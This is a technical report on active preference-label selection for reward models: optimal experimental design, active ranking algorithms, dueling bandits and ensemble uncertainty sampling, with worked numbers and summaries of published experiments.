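*Towards the D-Optimal Online Experiment Design for Recommender Selection* (2021) states that the D-optimal and G-optimal designs are the same for a linear reward model. This is true when every observation is equally noisy. Under Bradley-Terry, the two designs are the same only if each variance is multiplied by $p(1-p)$, as in the test above. Without that factor, the G-optimal design for the three pairs gives 77% of the labels to $(2.4,0)$ and 23% to $(0,1)$, because the larger gap is harder to predict precisely.

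Each label adds a matrix of rank one to $M$, so for a real reward model with 4,096 features, the determinant of $M$ stays at zero until the developer has labelled at least 4,096 different pairs. The usual remedy is to add a prior term to $M$. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) describes this Bayesian version for the last layer of a neural reward model.

### The best design depends on the unknown reward

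All of these designs depend on the true weights through the factor $p(1-p)$, yet those weights are what the developer is trying to learn. In ordinary linear regression, by contrast, the information depends only on what one measures. *A Bayesian-Geometric Reading of Classical Model-Based Optimal Design* (2026) notes that textbooks typically state the criteria at the true parameter value. Statisticians call the resulting designs locally optimal.

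A wrong guess about the weight can multiply the number of labels a developer needs. With one feature of weight $\eta$, the best difference is $2.40/\eta$, so a developer who assumes a weight of 1 will choose pairs with $z=2.4$. If the weight is really 3, these pairs are less contested than expected. Annotators agree on them 99.9% of the time, and the developer needs 11 times as many labels as with the right design. If the weight is really ⅓, the pairs are more contested than expected, and the factor is only 3.2.

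The developer can get around this by working in stages. They label a first batch chosen without much knowledge, fit the weights, design the next batch as though the fitted weights were true, and repeat. *Eliciting Von Neumann-Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error* (2026) notes that Fisher-based criteria typically rely on such plug-in estimates or on posterior estimates. A Bayesian developer starts with a prior distribution over the weights, averages the criterion over it, and updates the distribution as labels arrive. The prior can come from old data, as in the work on recommender selection.

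One can also leave out $p(1-p)$ altogether. Guo, Dy and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerated Experimental Design for Pairwise Comparisons*, do this for settings such as medicine, where an expert compares the severity of disease in two patients. They maximise

$$\log\det\Big(\lambda I+\sum_{q}z_qz_q^\top\Big)$$

over sets of $K$ comparisons, where $\lambda I$ is the prior term. (Their version also counts any items that the expert has already classified individually.) No estimate of the reward appears in it, so the developer can choose the whole set before collecting a single comparison.

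Finding the best set exactly is computationally intractable, so Guo and colleagues build a set greedily, adding whichever pair raises the objective most at each step. Each pair improves the objective less than it would have if added earlier, and for objectives like this the greedy method achieves at least 63% ($1-1/e$) of the greatest possible improvement. The method rescales the features to shrink directions that earlier comparisons already cover well, then picks the two items that are farthest apart. Near-copies stay close together under any such rescaling, so the method avoids pairing them. By computing each item's rescaled position once instead of once per pair, the researchers selected comparisons from more than 100 million candidates with 400 features each in under an hour, whereas the straightforward version would have taken over ten days.

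This shortcut counts a pair whose outcome is certain as much as one that would split evenly. Ignoring $p(1-p)$ does little harm when gaps are 1 or less, because it only varies between 0.197 and 0.25 in that range. Most gaps may well be that small if a narrowed policy writes both responses, but many may be larger if one response comes from a much weaker model.

A more basic worry is that the formulas in all of these methods treat the features as fixed, but developers usually train the whole network, which changes the features as labels come in. Liu and colleagues point out that nobody has fully studied how good the resulting local approximations are.

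### When each response has its own score

Much of the classical theory gives each item in a fixed list, such as chess players, a separate score instead of using features. The formulas above still apply if $z$ has a 1 for one item, a −1 for the other and zeros elsewhere, as *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (2026) sets out. Every comparison then has a feature difference of the same size, so only $p(1-p)$ distinguishes the pairs, and close contests are the most informative.

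One can draw such a design as a graph, with a point for each item and a line for each pair to be compared. To estimate the scores of $m$ items, the lines must connect all the points, which takes at least $m-1$ lines. Kahle, Röttger and Schwabe (2019), in *The Semi-Algebraic Geometry of Optimal Designs for the Bradley-Terry Model*, prove that if a D-optimal design uses only $m-1$ pairs, those pairs must form a chain, in which each item is compared only with its neighbours, and each pair must get the same number of labels. So with four or more items, comparing everything with a single baseline is never D-optimal.

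When all the scores are equal, the best design divides the labels equally among all pairs. As the scores spread out, pairs drop out of the design. For three responses with equal gaps between neighbours, the formula of Kahle and colleagues implies that the chain is best once those gaps exceed about 1.06. At that threshold the best response beats the worst 89% of the time, and beyond it the developer should no longer compare the two directly. A 92% win rate was ideal in the one-weight example because a larger gap there came with a larger difference in the feature, whereas a larger gap here only makes the outcome more predictable.

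Röttger, Kahle and Schwabe (2022), in *Optimal Designs for Discrete Choice Models via Graph Laplacians*, measure how much a poor design costs. They define the D-efficiency of a design as

$$\left(\frac{\det M(a)}{\det M(a^*)}\right)^{1/(m-1)}$$

where $a^*$ is the D-optimal design. An efficiency of ½ means that twice as many observations are needed. They applied it to 633 cricket matches between 13 teams in the Indian Premier League. Given the estimated strengths of the teams, an equal number of matches between every two teams would have been 98.8% efficient. The real schedule, which of course had other purposes, was 77.5% efficient.

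Equal allocation is less efficient when scores vary more. In simulations with six items shown three at a time, Röttger and colleagues found that its average efficiency fell from 99% to 54% as the standard deviation of the scores rose from 0.5 to 2. For pairs, Kahle and colleagues give a four-item example in which equal allocation eventually requires twice as many observations as the best design.

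These results suggest that when responses are all about equally good, as they may be late in training, tailoring the design to their individual scores saves very little. Most of the possible saving comes from the features.

### When the aim is to get each winner right

D-optimal and G-optimal designs reduce uncertainty whether or not that uncertainty affects any decision. In *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, Zhao and Jun instead seek a reward model that picks the right winner in every pair from a fixed collection of prompts, each with two responses.

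For this aim, the width of a confidence interval is not enough. If the interval for a pair's gap runs from 1 to 5, it is wide, but the winner is already clear. If it runs from −0.2 to 0.3, it is much narrower and the winner is still in doubt. G-optimal design would work on the wide interval. Zhao and Jun would leave it alone and work on the narrow one, by minimising

$$\max_q\;\frac{\sqrt{z_q^\top M(a,\eta)^{-1}z_q}}{|\eta^\top z_q|}$$

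The numerator is the uncertainty of the predicted gap, and the denominator is the true gap. If the gap is halved and nothing else changes, establishing the winner takes four times as many comparisons.

Even so, the developer need not label the closest pairs. In the one-weight case, $z$ cancels from the ratio, so the winner of every pair depends only on whether the weight is positive and is equally uncertain. The most efficient way to determine the winner of a near-copy pair is therefore to label a pair with a larger difference.

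Because the true gaps are unknown, the algorithm estimates them in stages:

1. It collects a warm-up set with a G-optimal design and fits the weights.
2. In each round, it chooses a design for the pairs whose winners are still in doubt, collects labels and refits.
3. It removes every pair whose predicted gap exceeds a threshold, halves the threshold and continues until no pairs are left.
4. It collects fresh labels on all the comparisons chosen in step 2 and fits the final reward model to those alone.

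The last step roughly doubles the cost of the main phase. It is included because the confidence bound that Zhao and Jun use is valid only if the choice of comparisons did not depend on the labels in the fit.

They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$ the final model gets every winner right. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels is at most

$$\rho^*+\frac{d^2}{\kappa_0}$$

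where $\rho^*$ is the square of the minimised ratio, $d$ the number of features and $\kappa_0$ the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the pairs. The result assumes that the reward really is linear in the features, that the preference model is correct, that no feature difference is longer than 1 and that there are no exact ties. The algorithm must also know a lower bound on $\kappa_0$ in advance.

The $\rho^*$ term is close to the best possible. Zhao and Jun show that it is within a factor of $1/(8\kappa_B)$ of a lower bound on the number of comparisons needed by any method with the same guarantee, where $\kappa_B$ is the value of $p(1-p)$ at the largest gap. This factor is about 2.8 if the largest gap is 3, and about 19 if it is 5.

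Earlier guarantees for this kind of problem covered only the worst case, so this is progress in theory. Developers can't yet use it to decide how many labels to buy. For 100 pairs with 15 features and a 5% chance of failure, the warm-up formula alone requires more than four million labels, while Zhao and Jun used 75 in their own experiment of that size.

They also propose a simpler rule for practical use. At each step, label the pair with the largest value of

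$$\text{confidence width}-|\text{predicted gap}|$$

which is how far the interval would have to shrink before it excluded zero. Uncertainty sampling, an older method, simply takes the smallest predicted gap and so tends to pick near-copies. The new rule mostly avoids them, because a near-copy has a narrow interval as well as a small gap, so little uncertainty remains to be removed.

The new rule can need far fewer labels than a G-optimal method. Suppose there are $d$ pairs, each with its own feature, and all the gaps are 1 except for one small gap $\varepsilon$. A G-optimal method labels all the pairs about equally until it resolves the hardest one, which takes on the order of $d/\varepsilon^2$ labels. The new rule stops labelling each easy pair once it is settled, so it needs about $d+1/\varepsilon^2$. With 100 pairs and a smallest gap of 0.1, the G-optimal method needs about 10,000 labels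 and the new rule about 200, ignoring constants and logarithms.

The hardest pair may not be worth so much effort. A reward model that picks the wrong winner when the gap is 0.1 has made a small mistake, but the objective counts it the same as a large one. Zhao and Jun argue that a reward model should capture fine distinctions and not just identify the best response. This is partly convincing, because policy training magnifies small gaps. But they leave open how the reward model's accuracy affects the final policy.

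Zhao and Jun tested the simple rule on Anthropic's HH-RLHF comparisons, using features from a small frozen language model (Gemma 2, with 2 billion parameters), batches of 50 labels and 50 repeated runs. The rule predicted held-out preferences more accurately than five other methods, including random selection. D-optimal design did well early but then improved little, while uncertainty sampling began slowly and nearly caught up. Zhao and Jun attribute D-optimal design's pattern to its ignoring the labels, but the labels do weakly influence the version they define, because it uses the current estimate to calculate $p(1-p)$.

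In another test, each trained reward model chose the best of eight new responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and two larger reward models judged the choices. The new rule beat all five alternatives at each of three labelling budgets. Its lead over D-optimal design was small, and some of the confidence intervals included zero.

The staged algorithm, the one with the guarantee, was tested only on artificial data. Of the 100 pairs, 60 had large gaps. The other 40 were what this report calls near-copies, with gaps below 0.1 and feature differences only 0.15 long. Uncertainty sampling used most of its labels on the near-copies, even though a label on one of the other 60 pairs gave 35 to 40 times as much information in total, and it did far worse than every other method. The staged algorithm established the most winners at both 10,048 and 20,000 labels. A winner counted as established if the pair's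 predicted gap exceeded its estimated uncertainty, which is close to what the algorithm is designed to achieve.

The theory could not be fully tested on the real data. HH-RLHF has only one label per pair, so no method could ask for a second, and "correct" meant agreeing with a single annotator. The pairs were also fixed in advance, so the experiments only covered which of them to label. A developer with sixteen new responses to each prompt must also decide which responses to pair.

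## What do active ranking algorithms offer when labels are limited?

Active ranking algorithms start from a fixed list of items and choose each comparison based on earlier answers, until they find the best item or rank the whole list. Most give each item a separate score and ignore its features. Their main advantage is that researchers have proved how many labels they need, which depends mostly on how close the items are.

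### The price of settling one pair

Suppose that a share $p$ of annotators prefers the better of two responses, and the developer collects $Q$ independent labels and goes with the majority. Heckel, Shah and colleagues (2016), in *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help*, apply Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its expected value. It implies that the majority picks the wrong response with probability at most

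$$e^{-2Q(p-1/2)^2}$$

To bring this down to 5%, $Q$ must be at least $\log 20/\big(2(p-\tfrac12)^2\big)$. That is about 150 labels if 60% of annotators prefer the better response, and about 15,000 if 51% do.

| Prefer the better response | Reward gap (Bradley-Terry) | Labels for 5% error | Average reward lost by guessing instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 15,000 | 0.02 |
| 55% | 0.20 | 600 | 0.10 |
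| 60% | 0.41 | 150 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 1.10 | 24 | 0.55 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 10 | 1.10 |

The inequality overestimates how many labels are needed. A normal approximation gives about 65 for the 60% pair and about 6,800 for the 51% pair, so the 51% pair still needs about 100 times as many.

Based on the last column, the 15,000 labels don't seem worth collecting. Guessing between the 51–49 responses loses 0.02 of reward on average, the same as a 5% error rate on the 60–40 pair. Policy training magnifies small gaps, so the policy might end up giving the slightly worse response nearly every time, but even then it would lose only 0.04 per answer.

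Carpentier and Locatelli (2016), in *Tight (Lower) Bounds for the Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification Bandit Problem*, distinguish the probability of picking the wrong item from the simple regret, which is the average gap between the best item and the chosen one. Most guarantees for active ranking limit the probability of a mistake. Under these guarantees, a mistake on a near-tie counts as much as any other, so an algorithm that must meet one will spend most of its labels on near-ties.

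### Sorting with unreliable answers

Computers sort lists by comparing items, and Maystre and Grossglauser (2015), in *Just Sort It! A Simple and Effective Approach to Active Preference Learning*, study what happens when some of the answers are wrong. They use Quicksort, which works as follows:

1. Pick an item at random as the pivot.
2. Compare every other item with the pivot once, and separate the winners from the losers.
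3. Repeat within each group until no group has more than one item.

Quicksort needs on the order of $n\log n$ comparisons to sort $n$ items, however many of the human labels are wrong, and it never compares the same pair twice. If all the labels are correct, sorting sixteen responses takes 51 comparisons on average, out of 120 possible pairs.

Quicksort never revisits a comparison, so a wrong answer can misplace items that weren't part of it. Maystre and Grossglauser bound the total error, which is the number of places each item ends up from its true position, summed over all items. This total is at most twice the sum, over all wrong answers, of how far apart the two compared items are in the true ranking. Under Bradley-Terry, most wrong answers involve items that are close together, so each adds little to the total. If the average gap between neighbours is also about the same throughout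 the list, one sort leaves the average item only a limited number of places off, however long the list is.

Getting nearly every position right requires sorting the list many times. The proof allows for on the order of $n\log^6 n$ comparisons, against $n^2$ for random pairs. Ignoring constants, $n\log^6 n$ is smaller than $n^2$ only for lists of more than about 24 million items, so the bound can't be used to predict how many comparisons sixteen responses would need.

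Maystre and Grossglauser recommend sorting the list repeatedly until the budget runs out, then discarding the sorted orders and fitting a Bradley-Terry model to all the labels. They tested this on 100 kinds of sushi, using the real preferences of 5,000 people. From about 1,000 comparisons on, repeated sorting ranked the sushi as accurately as two Bayesian methods that search for the most informative pair at every step. The Bayesian methods took several hours to select 10,000 pairs, while sorting took a fraction of a second. On 6,120 animated images, with labels simulated from a model of real votes, a version that used a different sorting algorithm, Mergesort, needed about half as many comparisons as random selection to reach the same accuracy.

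Uncertainty sampling, which picks the two items with the closest estimated scores, gradually fell behind on the sushi data because it kept choosing the same few pairs that it could not separate. On the image data, a variant that needed less computation compared each image only with its nearest neighbours in the current ranking. After a million comparisons, its error was more than five times that of choosing pairs at random. Sorting avoids this repetition without estimating scores, because each pair can get at most one label per sort.

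### Questions that earlier answers have settled

Features can make many comparisons unnecessary. In Jamieson and Nowak's *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons* (2011), every item has a known position in a space of $d$ dimensions. The person has an unknown ideal point and prefers whichever item is nearer to it. Linear reward models are a special case. Each answer shows which side of the boundary midway between the two items contains the ideal point, so the answers gradually confine it to a small region.

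The algorithm goes through the items in random order and pairs each new item with every earlier one. It asks for a label only if the boundary between the two items crosses the region consistent with the person's earlier answers. Otherwise, those answers already determine the label.

If every answer is right and all the possible rankings are equally likely, the algorithm can rank $n$ items in $d$ dimensions with at most a constant times $d\log n$ labels on average. This is close to the minimum, because only about $n^{2d}$ rankings are possible. In simulations with 100 items, it never used more than twice the theoretical minimum. Jamieson and Nowak's bound implies that with randomly chosen pairs, even a 50% chance of determining the ranking requires labels for at least 71% of all pairs in two dimensions and 93% in ten.

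A single wrong answer rules out the true ideal point and corrupts every later inference. If annotators make independent errors, the developer can take a majority vote on each question. With sixteen items and 40% of labels wrong, the formula requires about 390 votes per question for 95% confidence in the whole ranking. With 49% wrong, as when two items are nearly tied, it requires about 39,000.

A single annotator may repeat a mistake when asked the same question again, so Jamieson and Nowak replace the repeated question with comparisons to other items that may lie between the two in the ranking. They tested this on people's judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, with the sounds placed on a two-dimensional map. The method used 14.5% of the comparisons on average and contradicted 31% of the recorded judgements. That 31% partly reflects the map, which itself contradicted 23% of the judgements.

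### Elimination by win rate

The algorithm of Heckel and colleagues needs neither features nor the Bradley-Terry model. It scores each item by its win rate, the probability that it beats an opponent drawn at random from the rest of the list. To find the top $k$ items, it goes through these steps:

1. Compare each undecided item with a random opponent from the whole list, and update the item's estimated win rate.
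2. Calculate a margin of error, which shrinks as the comparisons accumulate.
3. Accept an item once its win rate is clearly above that of the item in place $k+1$. Reject it once its win rate is clearly below that of the item in place $k$.
4. Continue until every item is in or out.

With more dividing lines, the same procedure ranks the whole list. It assumes that labels are independent, that each pair's win probability stays constant and that no two items on opposite sides of a dividing line are tied. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the number of labels it needs is the sum over all items of $1/(\text{gap})^2$, where the gap is the difference in win rate between an item and the nearest one across a dividing line.

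Suppose sixteen responses have win rates evenly spaced 3 points apart, from 72.5% down to 27.5%. The sum is about 2,900 for finding the best response and 17,800 for ranking all of them. Finding the best takes fewer comparisons because the algorithm soon stops testing the weak responses, whereas in a full ranking every response must be separated from a close neighbour. A method that compares random pairs needs on the order of the larger number even to find the best. In this example, adaptive selection therefore reduces the comparisons needed to find the best response by a factor of about six, but saves very little on the full ranking.

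Win rates are comparable only because opponents are chosen at random. Gu and Koenker (2021), in *Ranking and Selection from Pairwise Comparisons*, simulated 100 players and found that counting wins fails badly when players of similar ability meet more often. A strong player who faces mostly strong opponents wins only about half the time. Fitting a Bradley-Terry model accounts for opponents' strength, so a developer who deliberately pairs close responses should fit one instead of counting wins.

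### What the Bradley-Terry assumption can save

One might expect an algorithm to need far fewer labels if it knows that the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone model holds. Heckel and colleagues prove that the saving is at most a constant and a logarithmic factor, provided that no win probability is close to 0 or 1. Even an algorithm that knows the exact curve linking score gaps to probabilities needs at least

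$$c\,\log\frac{1}{2\delta}\;\sum\frac{1}{(\text{gap})^2},\qquad c=\frac{p_{\min}}{2.004}\left(\frac{\text{smallest slope of the curve}}{\text{largest slope of the curve}}\right)^{2}$$

labels on average, where $\delta$ is the permitted probability of error and $p_{\min}$ the smallest win probability.

The proviso matters because $c$ falls sharply as win probabilities move away from 50%. For Bradley-Terry, $c$ is 0.164 if all win probabilities lie between 37.5% and 62.5%, and 0.07 if they lie between 25% and 75%. If reward gaps run up to 3, $c$ is 0.0008, too small to rule out large reductions in comparisons. When outcomes are almost certain, sorting finds the best item in about $n\log n$ comparisons, while elimination by win rate takes about $n^2\log n$. The theorem is therefore most relevant late in training, when the policy has narrowed and its responses are similar in quality.

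In simulations with ten items, elimination needed fewer labels than two algorithms designed for Bradley-Terry-like data, except when some win probabilities were very close to 1. When a fraction of the Bradley-Terry probabilities were replaced with random numbers, elimination kept working, but the other two algorithms made many more mistakes.

Heckel and colleagues' result concerns the curve, not the items' features, so it does not rule out the large reduction in comparisons that Jamieson and Nowak get from knowing where the items lie.

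### A fixed budget instead of a fixed error rate

Elimination by win rate stops when it reaches the required confidence, so nobody knows beforehand how many labels it will need. A developer with a fixed labelling budget knows the number of labels but not the chance of error. According to *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023), methods for this case either divide the budget into phases and discard items after each phase, or choose every sample using confidence bounds. The methods with phases perform better in experiments and have the best guarantees.

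The active ranking algorithm Sequential Halving drops the worse half of the surviving items in each round (*An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration*, 2025). It was designed for items that can be measured individually, but it also works when items are compared with random survivors. With 480 labels for sixteen responses, each of the four rounds gets 120 labels. Every response takes part in 15 comparisons in the first round, 30 in the second and 60 in the third, and the last two are then compared 120 times. If 60% of annotators prefer one of the finalists, that response wins the final round about 99% of the time.

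An algorithm can need more samples when its budget is fixed than when its error rate is fixed. Let $H$ be the sum of $1/(\text{gap})^2$ over all the items except the best. With a fixed error rate $\delta$, an algorithm needs roughly $H\log(1/\delta)$ samples even if it is not given $H$, because it can keep sampling when the problem turns out to be hard. With a fixed budget it can't, and Carpentier and Locatelli prove that any method that is not given $H$ will need about $\log K$ times as many samples on some problems with $K$ items. For sixteen items $\log K$ is about 2.8, though the constants in the proof are too loose to take this factor literally.

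*Tree-Guided Identify-Then-Exploit* (2026) shows that a knockout tournament with a fixed number of labels per match guarantees a given error rate if the developer knows the smallest margin by which the best response beats any other. Suppose that at least 60% of annotators prefer the best of sixteen responses to any other. That response has to win four matches. By Hoeffding's inequality, 220 labels per match limit its chance of losing any of the four to 5%, so the fifteen matches need 3,300 labels in total. The results of the other matches do not affect this limit, so near-ties among the weaker responses require no extra labels.

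### Dueling bandits

In the dueling-bandit problem, the algorithm also pays for showing people poor items. Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, define the regret of a comparison as the average margin by which the best item would beat the two on show. This makes sense for a search engine that learns from its users. Their rule keeps an optimistic estimate of the probability that item $i$ beats item $j$:

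$$u_{ij}=\frac{w_{ij}}{n_{ij}}+\sqrt{\frac{\alpha\log t}{n_{ij}}}$$

Here $w_{ij}$ is the number of times $i$ has beaten $j$, $n_{ij}$ is the number of comparisons between them, $t$ is the total number of comparisons so far, and $\alpha$ is a constant above ½. At each step, the rule picks a champion at random from the items whose optimistic estimated chance of winning is at least ½ against every other item. The challenger is the item with the highest optimistic estimated chance of beating the champion. After the comparison, the rule updates the counts and repeats.

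Once the best item is clear, the rule mostly compares it with itself, which adds no regret but provides no new information. This is the wrong incentive for a developer who pays annotators to label responses in order to learn from the labels.

The rule assumes only that a Condorcet winner exists, meaning an item that beats each of the others more than half the time. *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits* (2018) bounds its total regret after $T$ comparisons among $K$ items on the order of $K^2+K\log T$. The Condorcet winner need not have the highest win rate. If A beats both B and C 51% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, A is the Condorcet winner, but elimination by win rate would choose B. This conflict cannot arise under the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone models.

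Without assuming a model such as Bradley-Terry, an algorithm can sometimes avoid having to resolve a near-tie with the winner. The Condorcet winner beats every other response, so the algorithm can rule out B by showing that it loses to any one of them. If B loses to A 51–49 but loses to D 80–20, then by Hoeffding's inequality 17 labels against D suffice, compared with 15,000 against A. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (Saad, Thuot and Verzelen, 2026) gives an algorithm that searches for such opponents and proves that its label count, including the labels used in the search, is optimal up to logarithmic factors. Under Bradley-Terry, however, the best response is also every other response's toughest opponent, so no other opponent would rule B out with fewer labels.

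### A Bayesian version

A Bayesian algorithm keeps a probability distribution over the items' scores and uses it to choose the next pair. The October 2026 study *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* tests this approach for teachers who rank essays by comparing them. It simulates lists of 5 to 25 items with 5 to 30 comparisons per item, at five levels of noise, and repeats each combination 50 times.

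The researchers compared six rules for choosing pairs. Two choose at random, with or without repeats, and an entropy rule chooses the pair whose order is most uncertain. The other three choose the pair whose next label is expected to most change the ranking, the uncertainty about each item's rank, or the separation between scores relative to their uncertainty.

The entropy rule gave the most accurate rankings up to moderate noise. With ten items and 100 comparisons, it put about two of the 45 pairs in the wrong order in the median run. At the highest noise level, the separation rule did slightly better, with about three wrong pairs instead of four for the same list.

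The entropy rule probably succeeded, even though uncertainty sampling failed on the sushi data, because these problems were easier and the budgets were too small for the rule to get stuck. The items in a typical pair differed by about 14 points, so the better one won about 98% of the time at moderate noise and about 84% of the time at the highest noise level. Comparisons between responses from a narrowed policy would be far closer.

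In another test at moderate noise, the researchers replaced 30% of the answers with coin tosses, and the median accuracy did not change. They suggest doing this could reduce the cost of human judgement. But a coin toss contains no information about the items, so the developer could leave those comparisons out instead.

The study also includes a proof that the estimates converge on the true scores, assuming a fixed list in which every pair keeps recurring. The proof does not cover the entropy rule, which had selected only 49% of the pairs after 450 comparisons among 15 items. Choosing one comparison in five at random raised that share to 72% but did not improve the ranking.

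### New responses every round

Online training violates most of the assumptions behind these algorithms. In Asghari and colleagues' experiment, each prompt gets sixteen new responses and a single label. Quicksort would need about 51 labels to sort the responses once, and one label is too few to estimate a separate score for each.

Each response is also used in only one round. Elimination saves labels by dropping items that have already lost, but here hardly any response would be compared twice anyway. The developer also can't carry win rates from one round to the next, because they depend on the opponents. A response that wins 70% of its comparisons against an early policy's outputs may lose most of its comparisons against a later policy's.

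A reward model avoids this problem by using features shared across prompts. Labels on a near-tie between different responses also improve its predictions on other prompts, so they are less wasteful than they appear from the Hoeffding figures.

Jamieson and Nowak's algorithm also uses features, but it cannot save labels within one prompt if there are many features. With $d$ features, every ordering of a list of up to $d+1$ items is normally possible. For sixteen responses and 4,096 features, the developer would have to pool answers across prompts before the features made any of them redundant, and noise in the labels would then make it unsafe to deduce answers strictly from earlier ones.

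Active ranking is much better suited to choosing which models should write the responses. Melikidze and colleagues use a fixed list of 30 source models, and any two of them can be compared repeatedly across prompts. Eliminating models by win rate could find the strongest on average, although that model may not write the best response to a particular prompt.

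## How many labels are saved by asking where the reward model is unsure?

Many recent experiments on language models fit several reward models to the same labels, then send annotators the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most. In one test on real human labels, a method of this kind needed one-third to two-thirds fewer labels than random selection. Google DeepMind reports a tenfold saving, but that figure includes the effect of other improvements to training. Some experiments found no saving.

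### Two reasons for a prediction near 50%

Suppose the reward model predicts that annotators will split evenly between the short and the long answer about red wine. It may have been trained on few labels that show how people weigh brevity against explanation. More labels would then reduce its epistemic uncertainty, which is a lack of knowledge about the reward. Or it may have been trained on plenty of such labels, and people disagree. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the labels themselves, which remains however many the developer collects. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) uses these standard terms.

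A single prediction of 50% fits either case, but an ensemble can tell them apart. The developer trains $K$ reward models from different random starting weights, and model $k$ gives its own probability $p_k$ that the annotator will prefer the first response. Write $\bar p$ for the average of these probabilities and $H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$ for the entropy, which is 1 bit at an even split and 0 when the outcome is certain. The information that a label is expected to give about the reward is then

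$$I=H(\bar p)-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}H(p_k)$$

The first term is the total uncertainty about the annotator's choice. The second is the average uncertainty that would remain if the developer knew which model was right. Researchers call this measure BALD, for Bayesian active learning by disagreement.

| Pair | Models' predictions | Total uncertainty | Information about the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
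| Near-copy | All 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Different responses, people known to be split | All 50% | 1 bit | 0 |
| Different responses, little data | Half 10%, half 90% | 1 bit | 0.53 bits |
| Clear winner | All 95% | 0.29 bits | 0 |

A rule based only on the average prediction treats the top three rows alike. Gleave and Irving suspect that this is why uncertainty sampling did no better than random selection in their experiment on summaries. Label randomness varied greatly from pair to pair and was often large enough to mask the uncertainty that more labels could reduce.

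When the models differ only slightly, the information is approximately

$$I\approx\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,v$$

in natural units, where $v$ is the variance of the predicted gap across the models. If the score is linear in the features, $v$ grows with the square of the feature difference, as the Fisher information does. Two near-copies have almost the same features, so every model predicts a gap close to zero and $v$ is tiny. An ensemble therefore estimates much the same quantity as D-optimal design, without needing a fixed list of features.

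A common, simpler rule picks the pair with the largest variance in $p_k$ itself. This variance is about $[p(1-p)]^2v$. The extra factor of $p(1-p)$ favors pairs on which annotators are more evenly split. In the earlier example with one weight, the simpler rule would choose pairs on which 82% of annotators prefer the better response, instead of the ideal 92%, and would need about 27% more labels than the ideal pairs.

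### Mixed results before 2023

The variance rule dates back at least to *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots and Atari players on comparisons of video clips one or two seconds long. They fitted three reward models, drew ten times as many pairs of clips as they needed, and kept the pairs with the highest variance. They repeated the training with random pairs, using 700 simulated labels for each robot task and 5,500 for each game. In some tasks, the variance rule gave worse results than random pairs. According to Gleave and Irving, it helped in around three-quarters of the tasks. A later dissertation, *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, examined these mixed results and concluded that the benefit depends strongly on the environment and task.

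Three models also give a very rough estimate of the variance. If the predictions are normally distributed, the estimate's typical error is about as large as the variance. With 100 models, the error is about 14% of the variance.

Christiano and colleagues also tested collecting all the labels at the start of training. The reward model then captured only part of the true reward. In Pong, the player sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to extremely long rallies. They concluded that labels generally need to be collected throughout training, but they drew no such general conclusion about how to select the pairs to label.

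Gleave and Irving tried ensembles on a language model in 2022. They had a pool of 92,858 human comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. At each step they drew sixteen comparisons at random and took the one that looked most informative, until they had 4,096 labels. They tested three rules for picking the most informative comparison, including the variance rule, and none beat random selection.

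To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the truth, so they could measure the ensemble's error on each pair. The ensemble's variance predicted its errors poorly, with a rank correlation of at most 0.36. They attribute this to a lack of variety among the members. They had fine-tuned every member from the same language model, so the members tended to make the same mistakes, which the variance between them can't reveal.

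*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several ways of estimating reward uncertainty and finds that the model's size and starting point matter most. Most earlier work started from a general pretrained model, and the comparison suggests it would have done better starting from one already tuned for reward modelling. Some of the early failures may therefore be due to poor uncertainty estimates rather than to asking for labels where uncertainty is high.

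### Google DeepMind's experiment

The most striking positive result comes from Asghari and colleagues, whose training rounds were described at the start. Their selection rule needs an ensemble, but training 100 separate nine-billion-parameter reward models would take far too much compute, so they attach 100 heads to one large network. Each head is a small neural network that turns the large network's representation of a response into a score. Together, the heads add well under 5% to the parameter count.

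Each head adds the outputs of two parts, one with random weights that never change and one that learns from the labels. Where there are plenty of labels, the trainable parts can compensate for the random ones, and the heads come to agree. Where labels are scarce, the random parts keep the heads' predictions different, which is one way to address the problem Gleave and Irving ran into.

Once the policy has written its sixteen responses to each prompt, the round continues as follows:

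1. Every head scores every response.
2. For each possible pair, the algorithm converts each head's two scores into a Bradley-Terry probability, and calculates the variance of the 100 probabilities.
3. The annotator labels the pair with the highest variance for each prompt.
4. The labels update the large network together with a separate main head, which gives the best single estimate of the reward. They then update the trainable part of each of the 100 heads, with the large network held fixed.
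5. The policy trains on the main head's scores.

Asghari and colleagues give examples of the pairs with the highest and lowest variance. One prompt asks whether a comment about getting water from foods such as lettuce and melons is positive or negative. In the lowest-variance pair, the answers are "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." In the highest-variance pair, one answer is "positive" and the other "Neutral."

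The other prompt asks for the main reason behind Executive Order 6102, a 1933 order against hoarding gold. The responses in the lowest-variance pair are single sentences that differ by a few words. Those in the highest-variance pair agree that the order was meant to free the Federal Reserve to increase the money supply, but one supports this by explaining the gold standard and the Depression, while the other quotes the article and describes the rule that required 40% gold backing for banknotes. Annotators could well split evenly on this pair, even though the two responses are clearly not near-copies.

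These examples come from the initial reward model, before it had trained on any labels. The heads were still random functions, so the variance could only reflect how different the responses were in the large network's representation. Avoiding near-copies therefore requires no knowledge of people's preferences. A rule that pairs the two least similar responses needs much less compute and might have made similar choices at this stage, but Asghari and colleagues did not test one. Labels help the variance rule later, once the heads agree that one response is clearly better and the variance for that pair falls.

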